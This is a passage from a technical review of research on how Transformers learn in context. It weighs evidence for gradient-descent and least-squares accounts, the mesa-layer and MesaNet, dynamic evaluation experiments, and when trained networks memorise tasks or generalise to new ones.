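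Fu and colleagues reply that preconditioned gradient descent still reduces the error by a constant factor per step, while the Transformer speeds up. That is true if the preconditioner stays the same, but GD++ changes the inputs at every layer, which has the same effect as changing the preconditioner. When the predictions are written as sums of powers of $S$, each plain gradient step raises the highest power by one, and each Newton step roughly doubles it. Each GD++ layer replaces $S$ with $S(I-\gamma S)^2$, which triples the highest power. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that Vladymyrov and colleagues later found a variant of gradient descent that mimics Newton's method by approximating the inverse implicitly.

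Much of this dispute is about what to call a method that combines gradients with curvature. Both sides agree that deep networks do better than plain gradient descent. Comparing predictions from each layer probably can't resolve much more, because any two methods that approach least squares equally fast will make similar predictions. Interventions might resolve more. If the network stores an approximate inverse, an experimenter should be able to calculate in advance how altering it would change the prediction.

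### Learning to predict a moving system

The training prompts described so far consisted of examples and queries. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) instead trained Transformers to predict the next token of a sequence, an objective closer to that of language models. Each token was a vector $s_t$ describing the state of a system. In the simplest case, the next state was $s_{t+1} = Ws_t$ plus noise, and the network was not given $W$. The sequence was not divided into inputs and targets, so the network had to do this itself.

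The network combined consecutive tokens in its first attention layer. After that layer, a linear probe could recover the previous token almost perfectly from the current position, but not tokens further back. The vector at position $t$ then held both $s_{t-1}$ and $s_t$, which together are an example of how $W$ maps one state to the next. When the network could observe only part of the state, it needed more than one earlier token to predict the next, and the probe could recover about four earlier tokens. In systems with nonlinear dynamics, early MLP layers also learned features from which a probe could recover the hidden state.

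This token binding is what a previous-token head does in an induction circuit. But the later layers seem to work differently. An induction head's matching needs far more data as the vectors get longer, because close matches become rare. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced softmax layers one at a time with linear ones trained to imitate them. With long enough vectors, this hardly affected the loss, except when they replaced the first layer. Sharp matching depends on the softmax, so the later layers can't have relied much on such matching.

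The evidence about what these layers do instead varies with network size. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on tokens that already paired each input with its target, its weights almost exactly matched the gradient-step construction. With six linear layers, they could summarise each head's 3,200 parameters with 16 numbers and lose almost no accuracy, but they found the resulting formula hard to interpret and couldn't tie it exactly to their theory.

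For deeper networks, they therefore relied on probes and performance. Their proposed algorithm uses several layers to transform the current state towards

$$\Bigl(\sum_{i<t} s_i s_i^\top + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\Bigr)^{-1} s_t$$

and then takes one gradient step, where $1/\lambda$ is a ridge penalty. (The sum includes only states whose successors the network has already seen.) Probes recovered this transformed state more accurately in later layers, and did the same for the next token. The losses of softmax Transformers with three and seven layers also closely followed three and seven steps of the algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues had tuned the algorithm's settings for accuracy, not to imitate the networks, which makes the match more convincing. It is still a resemblance. The proposed algorithm and the Newton account also have the same outline, with many layers spent approximating an inverse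 and one multiplication by the data at the end.

Their most specific evidence is a mistake that the trained networks make on ordinary regression prompts of the form $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$. As examples were added, the networks' predictions first got worse, an effect also seen in language models, and then improved, but they never became as good as ordinary regression. Token binding, which pairs every token with its neighbour, explains this pattern. The network learns from the correct pairs $x_1 \to y_1$ and $x_2 \to y_2$ but also from the meaningless pair $y_1 \to x_2$. A prompt with ten examples contains nine of these false pairs. Least squares run on all neighbouring pairs showed the same early rise in error, and adding trained separator tokens to the prompt improved the networks' performance. These results strongly support the claim that the network builds its own training set by pairing neighbours,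 but they don't show which regression method it uses, because any accurate method applied to those pairs would go wrong in the same way.

### When training finds a gradient step and when the step fails

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved under what conditions next-token training leads to a gradient step in the simplest case. Their network was a single linear attention layer with the tokens already bound. In each sequence, $W$ rotated every coordinate, a complex number, by its own fixed angle without changing its size. The proof assumes that training proceeds in infinitely small steps from starting weights of a special form.

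Under these assumptions, the layer learns to perform one step of gradient descent from zero if the first token's coordinates are independent draws from the same distribution, with a mean of zero and finite moments. A Gaussian distribution meets these conditions, but with Gaussian starting tokens the layer's predictions are on average only a fifth of the correct value, even after training on very long sequences.

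The fifth comes from the step size, which is fixed in the weights. For long sequences, training sets it to

$$\frac{E[x^4]}{E[x^6]} = \frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6} = \frac{1}{5\sigma^2}$$

where $x$ is a coordinate of the first token and $\sigma^2$ its variance. The gradient multiplies the correct value of each coordinate by $x^2$, which is $\sigma^2$ on average, so the prediction averages one fifth of the truth. The right step size would be $1/x^2$, but this differs between coordinates and between prompts, and the layer can't adjust to it. Training settles on a small step because large coordinates contribute most to the squared error. If every sequence instead starts from a token with a single nonzero coordinate of fixed size, one step size suits them all and the predictions become exact.

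Zheng and colleagues proved that when every sequence starts with the same token, a vector of ones, the layer generally doesn't learn plain gradient descent. In their simulations it learned something closer to preconditioned gradient descent. So the algorithm depends on the data even in a one-layer network trained to predict the next token, and a network can run the expected algorithm and still predict badly.

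### Prompts unlike the training data

Testing a network on unfamiliar prompts is a good way to distinguish between algorithms that make the same predictions on familiar ones. For example, doubling all the inputs ruins the predictions of Zhang and colleagues' linear layer but would not change those of exact least squares.

The Newton construction by Fu and colleagues would fail more badly. It starts from $M_0 = \alpha S$, with $\alpha$ fixed in the weights. In the example with $S = 4$, doubling the inputs raises $S$ to 16 and changes the initial error factor from 0.6 to −5.4. Each Newton step squares this factor, so it grows to about 29 and then about 850. A trained network that coped well with doubled inputs would have to rescale its data or use a different method, whatever its predictions looked like on ordinary prompts. Trained networks also seem to depend on familiar data in more complicated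 tasks. Hsu and colleagues cite a numerical study in which Transformers could predict polynomials from a prompt if the test and training distributions were the same.

Most regression experiments also use independent examples, but successive pieces of real text are related. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, worked out what happens when the inputs in a prompt are correlated. For linear attention and a query independent of the examples, a prompt with $\ell$ correlated examples is worth as much as one with

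$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell$$

independent examples. Here $\rho$ is the variance of the noise. To get $k_2$, one adds up the squares of an example's correlations with every example in the prompt, including itself, and averages the totals. Independent examples give $k_2 = 1$, so nothing changes. If neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.61 and the correlation decays exponentially with distance, 40 noiseless examples are worth about 19 independent ones. With noise as strong as the signal, they are worth about 26, since similar inputs at least help to average out the noise. The formula assumes long inputs and correlations that fade well within the prompt, and it also described the softmax networks in their experiments fairly well.

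When the query was also correlated with the examples, linear attention improved modestly, but softmax attention improved much more. Letey and colleagues suggest that softmax attention can give extra weight to the examples most informative about the query, while linear attention has to compress them all into the same few sums. Their linear theory doesn't capture this advantage. A softmax network that looks like a gradient-based solver when the examples are independent may therefore use a method closer to matching when some of them resemble the query.

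## Whether gradient descent describes what language models do

In the regression experiments, gradient descent fits a small model that exists only in the Transformer's internal vectors. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made a stronger claim about ordinary language models. They argued that examples in a prompt act on the language model itself, much as fine-tuning (a few more steps of training) on those examples would.

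### Attention as a change to the weights

Their argument starts from a single layer with weights $W_0$. In gradient descent, each training input $x_i$ adds the product of an error signal $e_i$ and $x_i^\top$ to the weights. Given a new input $x$, the trained layer therefore outputs

$$\Bigl(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i^\top\Bigr)x = W_0x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

The last sum is linear attention, with the error signals as values and the past inputs as keys. Dai and colleagues ran this in reverse. If we drop the softmax and the scaling factor, a head's output for the query vector $q$ splits into a part from the text of the query, $X$, and a part from the examples, $X'$:

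$$W_VX(W_KX)^\top q + W_VX'(W_KX')^\top q = (W_{\text{zero-shot}} + \Delta W)\,q$$

Without any examples, the head would apply the matrix $W_{\text{zero-shot}}$. The examples add $\Delta W = \sum_i (W_Vx'_i)(W_Kx'_i)^\top$ to this matrix, and Dai and colleagues call the values $W_Vx'_i$ "meta-gradients".

The algebra is correct without the softmax, but it holds for any value vectors. In gradient descent, $e_i$ depends on the layer's error on example $i$, whereas the formula doesn't require $W_Vx'_i$ to be an error. The case for calling the computation gradient descent therefore has to come from experiments.

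Dai and colleagues used two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and six classification tasks, mostly about the sentiment or topic of a text. They either put up to 32 examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples, one step per example and in the same order. The fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices. They then compared the two versions of each model in four ways:

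| Comparison | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the queries that fine-tuning corrected, the share that the prompt also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of the attention weights within the query | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Agreement on which example tokens matter most | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random weights |

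The two similarities are cosines, which are 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The agreement in the last row is a rank correlation.

The high overlap in the first row is weak evidence, because the prompt worked much better than fine-tuning. On SST2, a sentiment task, the smaller model scored 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the examples in its prompt. A method that gets 92.7% of all queries right will probably get about that share of almost any subset right, and the measured overlap was 91.8%. The 66.7% overlap on SST5, which has five grades of sentiment, is more informative because the prompt gave only 45.0% accuracy overall. The large accuracy gap on SST2 also casts doubt on the claim that the two procedures do the same thing.

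Dai and colleagues also altered attention by analogy with momentum, adding a running average of earlier values. In models with 350 million weights, this raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the running average also gives more weight to recent tokens, which they note is known to help language models, so the improvement is only weak evidence that language models perform gradient descent.

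### What untrained models score

A similarity of 0.2 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated procedures would score. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, showed that pure noise can score higher. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each attention output to length 1 before calculating how much it had changed. Suppose the original output is $z$, and the two procedures add random vectors $r$ and $r'$, perpendicular to $z$ and to each other and each $\sqrt3$ times as long as $z$. Both new outputs are then twice as long as $z$, and the rescaled changes are

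$$\frac{z+r}{2\lVert z\rVert} - \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert} = \frac{r-z}{2\lVert z\rVert} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{r'-z}{2\lVert z\rVert}$$

Both contain the same $-z$, so their cosine similarity is ¼ although $r$ and $r'$ have nothing in common. Without the rescaling, the average similarity for the 1.3-billion-weight model fell from 0.187 to 0.102. The comparison of attention weights had a related fault. It compared the weights themselves, which are naturally similar in two slightly altered versions of one model, so Deutch and colleagues compared the changes instead.

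They then ran the same measurements on models that had never been trained. These models can't learn from their prompts, so any similarity to fine-tuning must have another cause.

| Measure | Model | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in attention output | Trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| | Untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Change in attention weights | Trained | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
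| | Untrained | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones. This holds for attention outputs, except on CB, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, but it is too strong for attention weights. The trained model's attention-weight score was six times as high as the untrained model's on SST5 and clearly higher on Subj, so training may have produced some real resemblance to gradient descent there. But the resemblance is much weaker than one would expect between two versions of the same algorithm.

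The order in which layers run is another reason to doubt the claim. Fine-tuning computes the error at the final output and passes it back through the later layers to update the early ones. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so an early layer can't use an error that depends on later layers.

Deutch and colleagues therefore tried a form of fine-tuning without this backward flow. They turned each layer's output directly into a next-token prediction, calculated its loss and used that loss to update only that layer. The average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention weights, although both fell on the topic task, AGNews. This version of gradient descent, which a forward pass could more plausibly imitate, is therefore a better match, but still not a close one.

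### Differences in behaviour

If two algorithms are equivalent, reordering the examples must affect both in the same way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) based an argument on this in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradients of all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but a language model's answer depends on the order of the examples in its prompt. Shen and colleagues measured how much LLaMA-7B's output probabilities varied across ten orderings of the same eight AGNews examples, and found that prompting and gradient descent differed in their sensitivity to order.

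The argument from batches doesn't fully apply to Dai and colleagues, because they fine-tuned on one example at a time, so their results also depended on the order of the examples. The more relevant result for them is that prompting and fine-tuning changed LLaMA-7B's output distribution differently. How the two compared also varied with the dataset, the model and the number of examples.

Shen and colleagues also objected to the hand-built weights that implement gradient descent in linear attention. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because rotating the coordinates of the residual stream would fill those matrices with nonzero numbers without changing what the construction computes. Testing whether real models behave like the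 construction would be more informative than checking their matrices for zeros.

They concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis. In a comment on the forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, Johannes von Oswald, first author on the original regression experiments, limited the claim to the simple problems studied in those experiments and wrote that he was looking for a way to test it in pretrained models.

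A more recent paper, *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng, 2026), describes such a test, which gives linear regression problems to TinyLlama, an open language model with 1.1 billion weights, and compares its errors with those of one gradient step and of GD++. But the paper reports no results for TinyLlama. Its findings on full-size language models come from a different task, in which GPT-4o-mini and Gemini sorted points into two clusters.

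### The rank-one identity

A prompt's effect can also be rewritten as a change to the MLP's weights, and this version keeps the softmax. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by an MLP that begins by multiplying its input by a matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output for a query token on its own, and $a'$ the output when the prompt is there too. They look for a change $M$ to the weights that makes up for removing the prompt:

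$$(W+M)\,a = W a', \qquad\text{which means}\qquad M a = W(a'-a)$$

Because $a^\top a = \lVert a\rVert^2$, one solution is

$$M = \frac{W(a'-a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

This is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have. Among all the solutions, it also has the smallest sum of squared entries. Suppose, for example, that the prompt moves the attention output from $a = (1,0)$ to $a' = (1,1)$:

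$$W = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad M = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad (W+M)\,a = \begin{pmatrix}4\\2\end{pmatrix} = W a'$$

The rest of the MLP receives the same numbers either way, so it gives the same output. In a real Transformer, the attention output also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream. To account for this, Dherin and colleagues also change a bias vector, which they compare to a task vector.

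Dherin and colleagues then add the prompt's tokens one at a time. Each new token changes $M$ a little, and they show that these changes have the form of gradient steps with a step size of $1/\lVert a\rVert^2$. But any sequence of changes has this form. An arbitrary change $G$ is a gradient step of size $h$ on a loss equal to $-1/h$ times the sum of the products of matching entries in $G$ and $W$. The gradient of this loss is $-G/h$, so one step adds exactly $G$. They acknowledge that this part is algebraic, and that their result holds for any prompt and any weights, even those a network has before training.

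This identity is too general to show that a model learns. An untrained Transformer reading random words satisfies it as exactly as a trained one reading good examples. Everything the network gets from the prompt is in the difference $a'-a$, which the formula takes as given. One would have to show that this difference makes the answers better to establish learning, and that it follows the gradient of a loss that measures success at the task to establish gradient descent. The change $M$ also depends on the query, whereas fine-tuning produces the same weights for every query.

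Dherin and colleagues conclude that a prompt acts as an implicit fine-tuning of the MLP, because the output is the same as if the MLP's weights had been changed. They note that the network never computes the new weights. They also have some evidence beyond this identity. In Transformers trained on linear regression, the implicit changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes from fine-tuning the MLP on the same examples, and they reduced the error similarly. In a one-layer regression model, a single change fitted to as many as 100 queries also worked well on new ones. These results suggest a task-relevant update, but the networks were trained specifically to do regression.

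Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the identity to every token position, to later blocks and to the layer normalisation that real Transformers use. If $f$ is the MLP's full input without the prompt and $g$ its input with it, the change to the weights is

$$\frac{W(g-f)\,f^\top}{\lVert f\rVert^2}$$

This brings the identity closer to the architecture of language models, but it also shows more clearly how general the identity is, since the formula works for any two vectors as long as $f$ isn't zero. In later blocks, the query's own vector may already contain information from the prompt, so removing the other positions there doesn't remove all of the prompt's effects. Innocenti and Achour checked the result on a five-layer regression model and suggest studying the updates in language models next.

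### Building the fit into a layer

Along with their experiments on dynamical systems, von Oswald and colleagues predicted that if Transformers use many layers to approximate a least-squares fit, they should improve when given a layer that computes the fit directly. This prediction is more useful than a mathematical identity because experiments could prove it wrong.

They called it the mesa-layer. It takes the usual keys $k_i$, values $v_i$ and query $q_t$, finds the matrix that best predicts the values from the keys so far,

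$$\Phi_t = \arg\min_\Phi\; \frac12\sum_{i\le t}\lVert v_i - \Phi k_i\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert\Phi\rVert^2 = \Bigl(\sum_{i\le t} v_ik_i^\top\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{i\le t} k_ik_i^\top + \tfrac1\lambda I\Bigr)^{-1}$$

and outputs $\Phi_tq_t$. This is ridge regression on the keys and values, repeated at every token. Linear attention uses only the first bracket.

DeltaNet, the error-correcting version of linear attention that Schlag and colleagues designed, comes in between. At each token it takes one gradient step on the squared error for the newest pair alone:

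$$\Phi_t = \Phi_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \Phi_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The difference appears when two keys overlap, as in the earlier regression example if the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) serve as keys and the targets 2 and 5 as their values. The layer processes the pairs in that order. The table assumes a negligible ridge penalty and a DeltaNet step just large enough to correct the newest error.

| Layer | Stored weights | Answer for (1, 0) | Answer for (1, 1) |
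|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | (7, 5) | 7 | 12 |
| DeltaNet | (3.5, 1.5) | 3.5 | 5 |
| Mesa-layer | (2, 3) | 2 | 5 |

After DeltaNet updates on the second pair, its weights fit that pair but no longer fit the first. It would need several more passes over the pairs to reach weights that fit both.

On the artificial sequences, a network with one softmax attention layer followed by one mesa-layer predicted better than a seven-layer softmax Transformer. But the original mesa-layer was impractical for large language models because it had to process tokens one at a time during training. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) removed this obstacle in *MesaNet*. Their version keeps the two sums in memory and solves for the output with the conjugate gradient method, which approaches the answer in a few steps and allows training to process many tokens in parallel. It also reduces the weight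 of older pairs by an amount that depends on the text.

They trained language models with 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion weights. At each size, the models differed only in the layer that moves information between tokens. MesaNet had a lower loss on held-out text at every size than DeltaNet, several other networks with a fixed-size memory, and the ordinary Transformer. It also did better than the other fixed-memory networks on benchmarks of in-context learning and of reasoning over long passages. But MesaNet needs more computation, since each solver step takes about as much as a whole linear attention layer.

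The prediction held, but this doesn't show that ordinary Transformers were approximating least squares all along. MesaNet replaces attention, and its closest relatives are networks that must compress the whole text into a matrix of fixed size. Storing pairs more accurately should help such a network regardless of what softmax attention does. The remaining differences also count against that conclusion. The Transformers were better at predicting tokens late in a text and at recalling specific items from it, where it helps to go back to an exact earlier token. Copying heads can do this, but a fitted matrix that summarises thousands of tokens can't do it reliably.

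### Adding real gradient steps

Researchers can also give a language model real gradient updates while it reads, a technique called dynamic evaluation. If reading a text already had the effect of fine-tuning on it, the extra updates should add little.

Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, tested this on five recent open models. Three use softmax attention, and the other two are hybrids in which three of every four blocks use Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet whose memory can fade. Each model read books in chunks of 128 tokens and could attend only to the 2,048 tokens before the current chunk. After measuring the loss on a chunk, Saka took one gradient step on it, changing only the output matrices of the MLPs in the last quarter of the network. Saka restored the original weights before each new book.

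| Model | Attention | Books | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Softmax | 98 | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Softmax | 20 | 8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Softmax | 20 | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Hybrid | 20 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Hybrid | 10 | 0.8% |

These results use the best step size for each model. With the step size that suited the Qwen3 models, the smaller hybrid got worse on every book tested.

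For the softmax models, the gradient updates were not redundant, and more context did not substitute for them. On 20 books, Qwen3-1.7B had a loss of 3.093 nats with 2,048 tokens of context and 3.091 with 32,000, but 2.922 with the short context and gradient updates. Saka attributes this to the updates shifting the model's predictions towards the book's vocabulary and style, which attention over a longer context apparently did not do.

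Gradient steps were just as poor a substitute for context. On RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, Qwen3-4B scored 84% with the full 4,000-token text and 32% with only the last 2,048 tokens. It scored 31% with those 2,048 tokens after its weights had been updated on the full text. Fine-tuning on individual facts partly worked. After 20 passes over each fact, Qwen3-4B recalled all of them in their original wording and half when Saka rephrased the question, compared with 83% when the fact was in the prompt. Fine-tuning on 30 facts in a row also lowered its score on a set of school arithmetic problems from 86.5% to 48.5%, mostly because it stopped giving answers in the required format. Putting a fact in the prompt doesn't change the weights, so it can't cause lasting damage of this kind.

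These results are evidence against the idea that reading a text is equivalent to fine-tuning on it, at least for the layers and step sizes that Saka tried. They don't rule out the narrower idea that some layers fit a small internal model to the prompt, because Saka updated the language model's own weights.

In the hybrids, some layers certainly fit such a model, because gradient steps on keys and values are part of their design. Saka argues that this is why further steps helped them so little. The explanation is reasonable, but Saka compared finished models from different series, which may differ in training data and much else besides attention. The two kinds of update also have different aims, since DeltaNet reduces the error in predicting values from keys, while Saka's steps reduced the error in predicting the next token.

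The models that von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues trained would allow a fairer comparison, since they differ only in the layer in question. If their DeltaNet models also gained almost nothing from added gradient steps while their softmax Transformers gained several per cent, the layer would have to be the cause.

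## Recalling trained tasks or learning new ones: what the training data decide

A Transformer can learn a task that was absent from its training data if it can fit a small model to the examples in its prompt, but not if the examples only help it identify a task it learned in training. In 2023 Pan and colleagues distinguished these two possibilities as "task learning" and "task recognition". Answering "Nairobi" could be pure recognition, but multiplying by 2.37 seems to require learning, unless the training data included that multiplier.

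### Random and reversed labels

Much of the early evidence came from giving language models wrong answers in their examples. Min and colleagues (2022) used random labels in classification prompts and found that accuracy fell only slightly. This looks like recognition of a trained task, where the examples show what kind of text and which labels to expect, and the model relies on its training for the rest. But *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that random labels test whether a model tolerates noise, not whether it can learn a different rule. Wei and colleagues (2023) had already tested this by consistently reversing the labels, so that every positive review counted as negative. Models of about GPT-3's size could eventually follow the reversed rule, but smaller ones couldn't.

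Size is probably not the only limit. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights, some without attention layers, learned reversed labels to some extent on text-understanding tasks. Changing a label from "positive" to "great" can also change accuracy by tens of percentage points, which suggests that models partly rely on what the labels usually mean.

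In its middle stage, the small network that Minegishi and colleagues trained attended to labels but not to their items. This suggests how labels can help even when they are attached to the wrong items. Suppose there are only two tasks, which never give an item the same label, and no label or item occurs twice in a prompt. The network then has two candidate answers for the query. If one of them appears among the four examples, it belongs to another item, so the other candidate must be right. With nine classes this happens half the time, and accuracy rises from 50% to 75%. Shuffling the labels among the examples wouldn't affect this method, but replacing them with random labels would, so it can explain only some of language models' robustness to wrong labels.

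None of these tests controls the models' training data, so other researchers have trained small networks on a known set of tasks. By 2025 and 2026, this work had changed the question from whether a Transformer recalls trained tasks or learns new ones to when each ability appears and why one sometimes replaces the other.

### How many training tasks it takes

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained Transformers on a fixed set of linear regression tasks, each with its own weight vector $w_i$. The inputs had eight entries, and a prompt held up to 16 noisy examples. In this setting, the memorising predictor averages the trained vectors according to how well they fit:

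$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,w_i}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $E_i$ is the total squared error of $w_i$ on the examples, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The generalising predictor is ridge regression. If the only trained slopes were 1 and 3 and a prompt's examples were generated with a slope of 2.4, the memorising predictor would converge to 3, while ridge regression would converge to 2.4.

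With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. To locate a threshold, Raventós and colleagues kept the number of tasks fixed and trained on more prompts, so that the network saw each task more often. The extra prompts made the network more like the memorising predictor when there were up to 16,384 tasks, but more like ridge regression when there were 32,768 or more, even though the memorising predictor would have had a lower training loss.

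They called this behaviour non-Bayesian because the network departs from the best predictor for its training tasks. It is still close to Bayesian if the prior covers every possible weight vector. On new tasks, the network also did better than a memorising predictor that blurred each trained vector by the best possible amount, which rules out a simple form of recall.

The threshold depends on the set-up. A smaller network crossed it between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. In the larger networks, the threshold roughly doubled each time the input length doubled. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the transition persists when the training tasks are more alike in some directions than in others, and that where it occurs doesn't depend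 on the tasks used for testing. More varied tasks can also speed up training. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) presents a theory in which a network first learns what the tasks have in common and then learns their differences much faster.

### Four phases and their circuits

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, studied the same question in sequences. They trained two-layer Transformers on a fixed set of Markov chains and identified four rules from the networks' predictions. Gibson and colleagues then traced each rule to a circuit in networks with attention and an MLP in both layers. Their chains had ten symbols, and $K$ is the number of chains in training.

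| Phase | Rule | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Single-symbol generalising | Predict each symbol as often as it has occurred in the prompt | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and the first MLP turns the average into a prediction |
| Single-symbol memorising | Use those frequencies to identify the trained chain, then apply its stored probabilities | The same averaging, after which both MLPs combine the result with the current symbol |
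| Pair memorising | Identify the trained chain from pairs of neighbouring symbols, then apply its stored probabilities | The first layer encodes each pair, the second attention layer averages the codes, and the second MLP decodes the average |
| Pair generalising | Predict from what followed the current symbol earlier in the prompt | A statistical induction head, which here also uses the first MLP |

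The pair-memorising circuit computes

$$\varphi_n = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n,\varphi_n)$$

where $\lambda$ encodes a pair of neighbouring symbols, $\varphi_n$ is a task vector, and $\psi$ uses it with the current symbol $s_n$ to predict the next one. The code for a pair can't simply be the sum of one vector for each symbol. The average would then depend only on how often each symbol occurred, and a long sequence of the form *a a b b a a b b* would look the same as *a b a b a b a b*.

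Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it into the network as it processed a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain. Linear probes suggested that the vector encodes how likely each trained chain is, rather than the pair frequencies. The same architecture can therefore learn either a task vector that selects a stored chain or an induction head that estimates a new one.

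A task vector can do more than select stored chains. Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to average evenly, which prevents an induction head from forming. The network still learned to generalise when it trained on enough chains and its internal vectors had about 100 numbers, enough to hold all the transition probabilities between ten symbols. Good predictions on new chains therefore don't prove that a network uses an induction head.

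### Two thresholds, one for speed and one for capacity

Almost all the networks started with the single-symbol generalising rule. What they did next depended on $K$:

| Number of chains | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | The network memorises the chains, first using single symbols and then, gradually, pairs |
| From about 94 to about 7,000 | Pair generalising appears suddenly, but pair memorising eventually replaces it |
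| Above about 7,000 | Pair generalising appears suddenly and should last |

The lower threshold comes from a race between circuits. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer with more chains. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gains more influence over the output. Training then improves that circuit faster and the other more slowly, so a small lead can decide the outcome. Of 64 networks trained at $K = 94$ from different starting weights, some formed an induction head early, and the others still hadn't formed one after 50,000 training steps.

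Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how fast the network learned each solution. Slowing the training of previous-token attention roughly doubled the threshold. The slower network could still represent exactly the same solutions, so this is good evidence for a race. Giving the second MLP the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorising, raised the threshold about tenfold.

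Between the thresholds, the network learns to generalise first, although memorising the chains eventually gives a lower training loss. Recognising a known chain takes fewer symbols than estimating an unknown one, so a network that has stored all the chains predicts better early in each sequence. But storing them takes training time and capacity, because each chain has 90 independent probabilities, which makes 630,000 for 7,000 chains.

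The upper threshold is an extrapolation, since no finite training run can show that a network will never memorise. The time that pair generalising lasted before being replaced grew roughly as $1/(7000-K)^2$, where $K$ is the number of chains. By this formula, it lasts four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000. A second estimate of the threshold, from the share of chains that the networks had memorised, was about 5,000. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the second MLP cut the number of chains it could handle by a factor of ten. The main difficulty therefore seems to be turning the task vector into the right probabilities.

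### Why generalisation fades

In 2023, Aaditya Singh, Stephanie Chan and colleagues described the loss of in-context learning during long training, which they called transience. Park and colleagues saw it in networks trained on 128 chains. The error on new chains dropped after about 600 steps and later rose again, while the error on trained chains did not. A weighted average of the four rules reproduced the networks' predictions almost exactly. Park and colleagues fitted the weights using only sequences from trained chains, yet the same weights predicted how the error on new chains would change. This is strong evidence that in-context learning fades because the networks shift between rules, not because they get worse in general.

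Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues explain the shift as a trade-off between loss and complexity in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). Training favours simple solutions, and the memorising predictor gets more complex with every task it has to store. The memorising predictor has lower loss, but early in training this advantage is too small to outweigh its complexity, so the network behaves more like the generalising predictor. As the network sees more data, the advantage in loss adds up and the network shifts towards memorising. With three fitted numbers, the theory closely predicted networks' outputs throughout training on regression, classification and guessing the contents of urns. It doesn't use the networks' weights, so it doesn't explain which circuits produce those outputs.

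Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived the timing without fitting any numbers. In their artificial data, each document draws $T$ words at random from one of $D$ topics, and a topic is a list of probabilities for $V$ words. After training on $N$ documents, the best possible learner of the topics has an average extra loss of about

$$\frac{D\,V}{2\,N\,T}$$

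which is half the number of unknown probabilities for each training word. Specialising in the trained topics therefore takes more training words than there are probabilities. With 512 topics, 32 words and documents of 128 words, there are about 16,384 probabilities, and specialisation should begin after around 128 documents.

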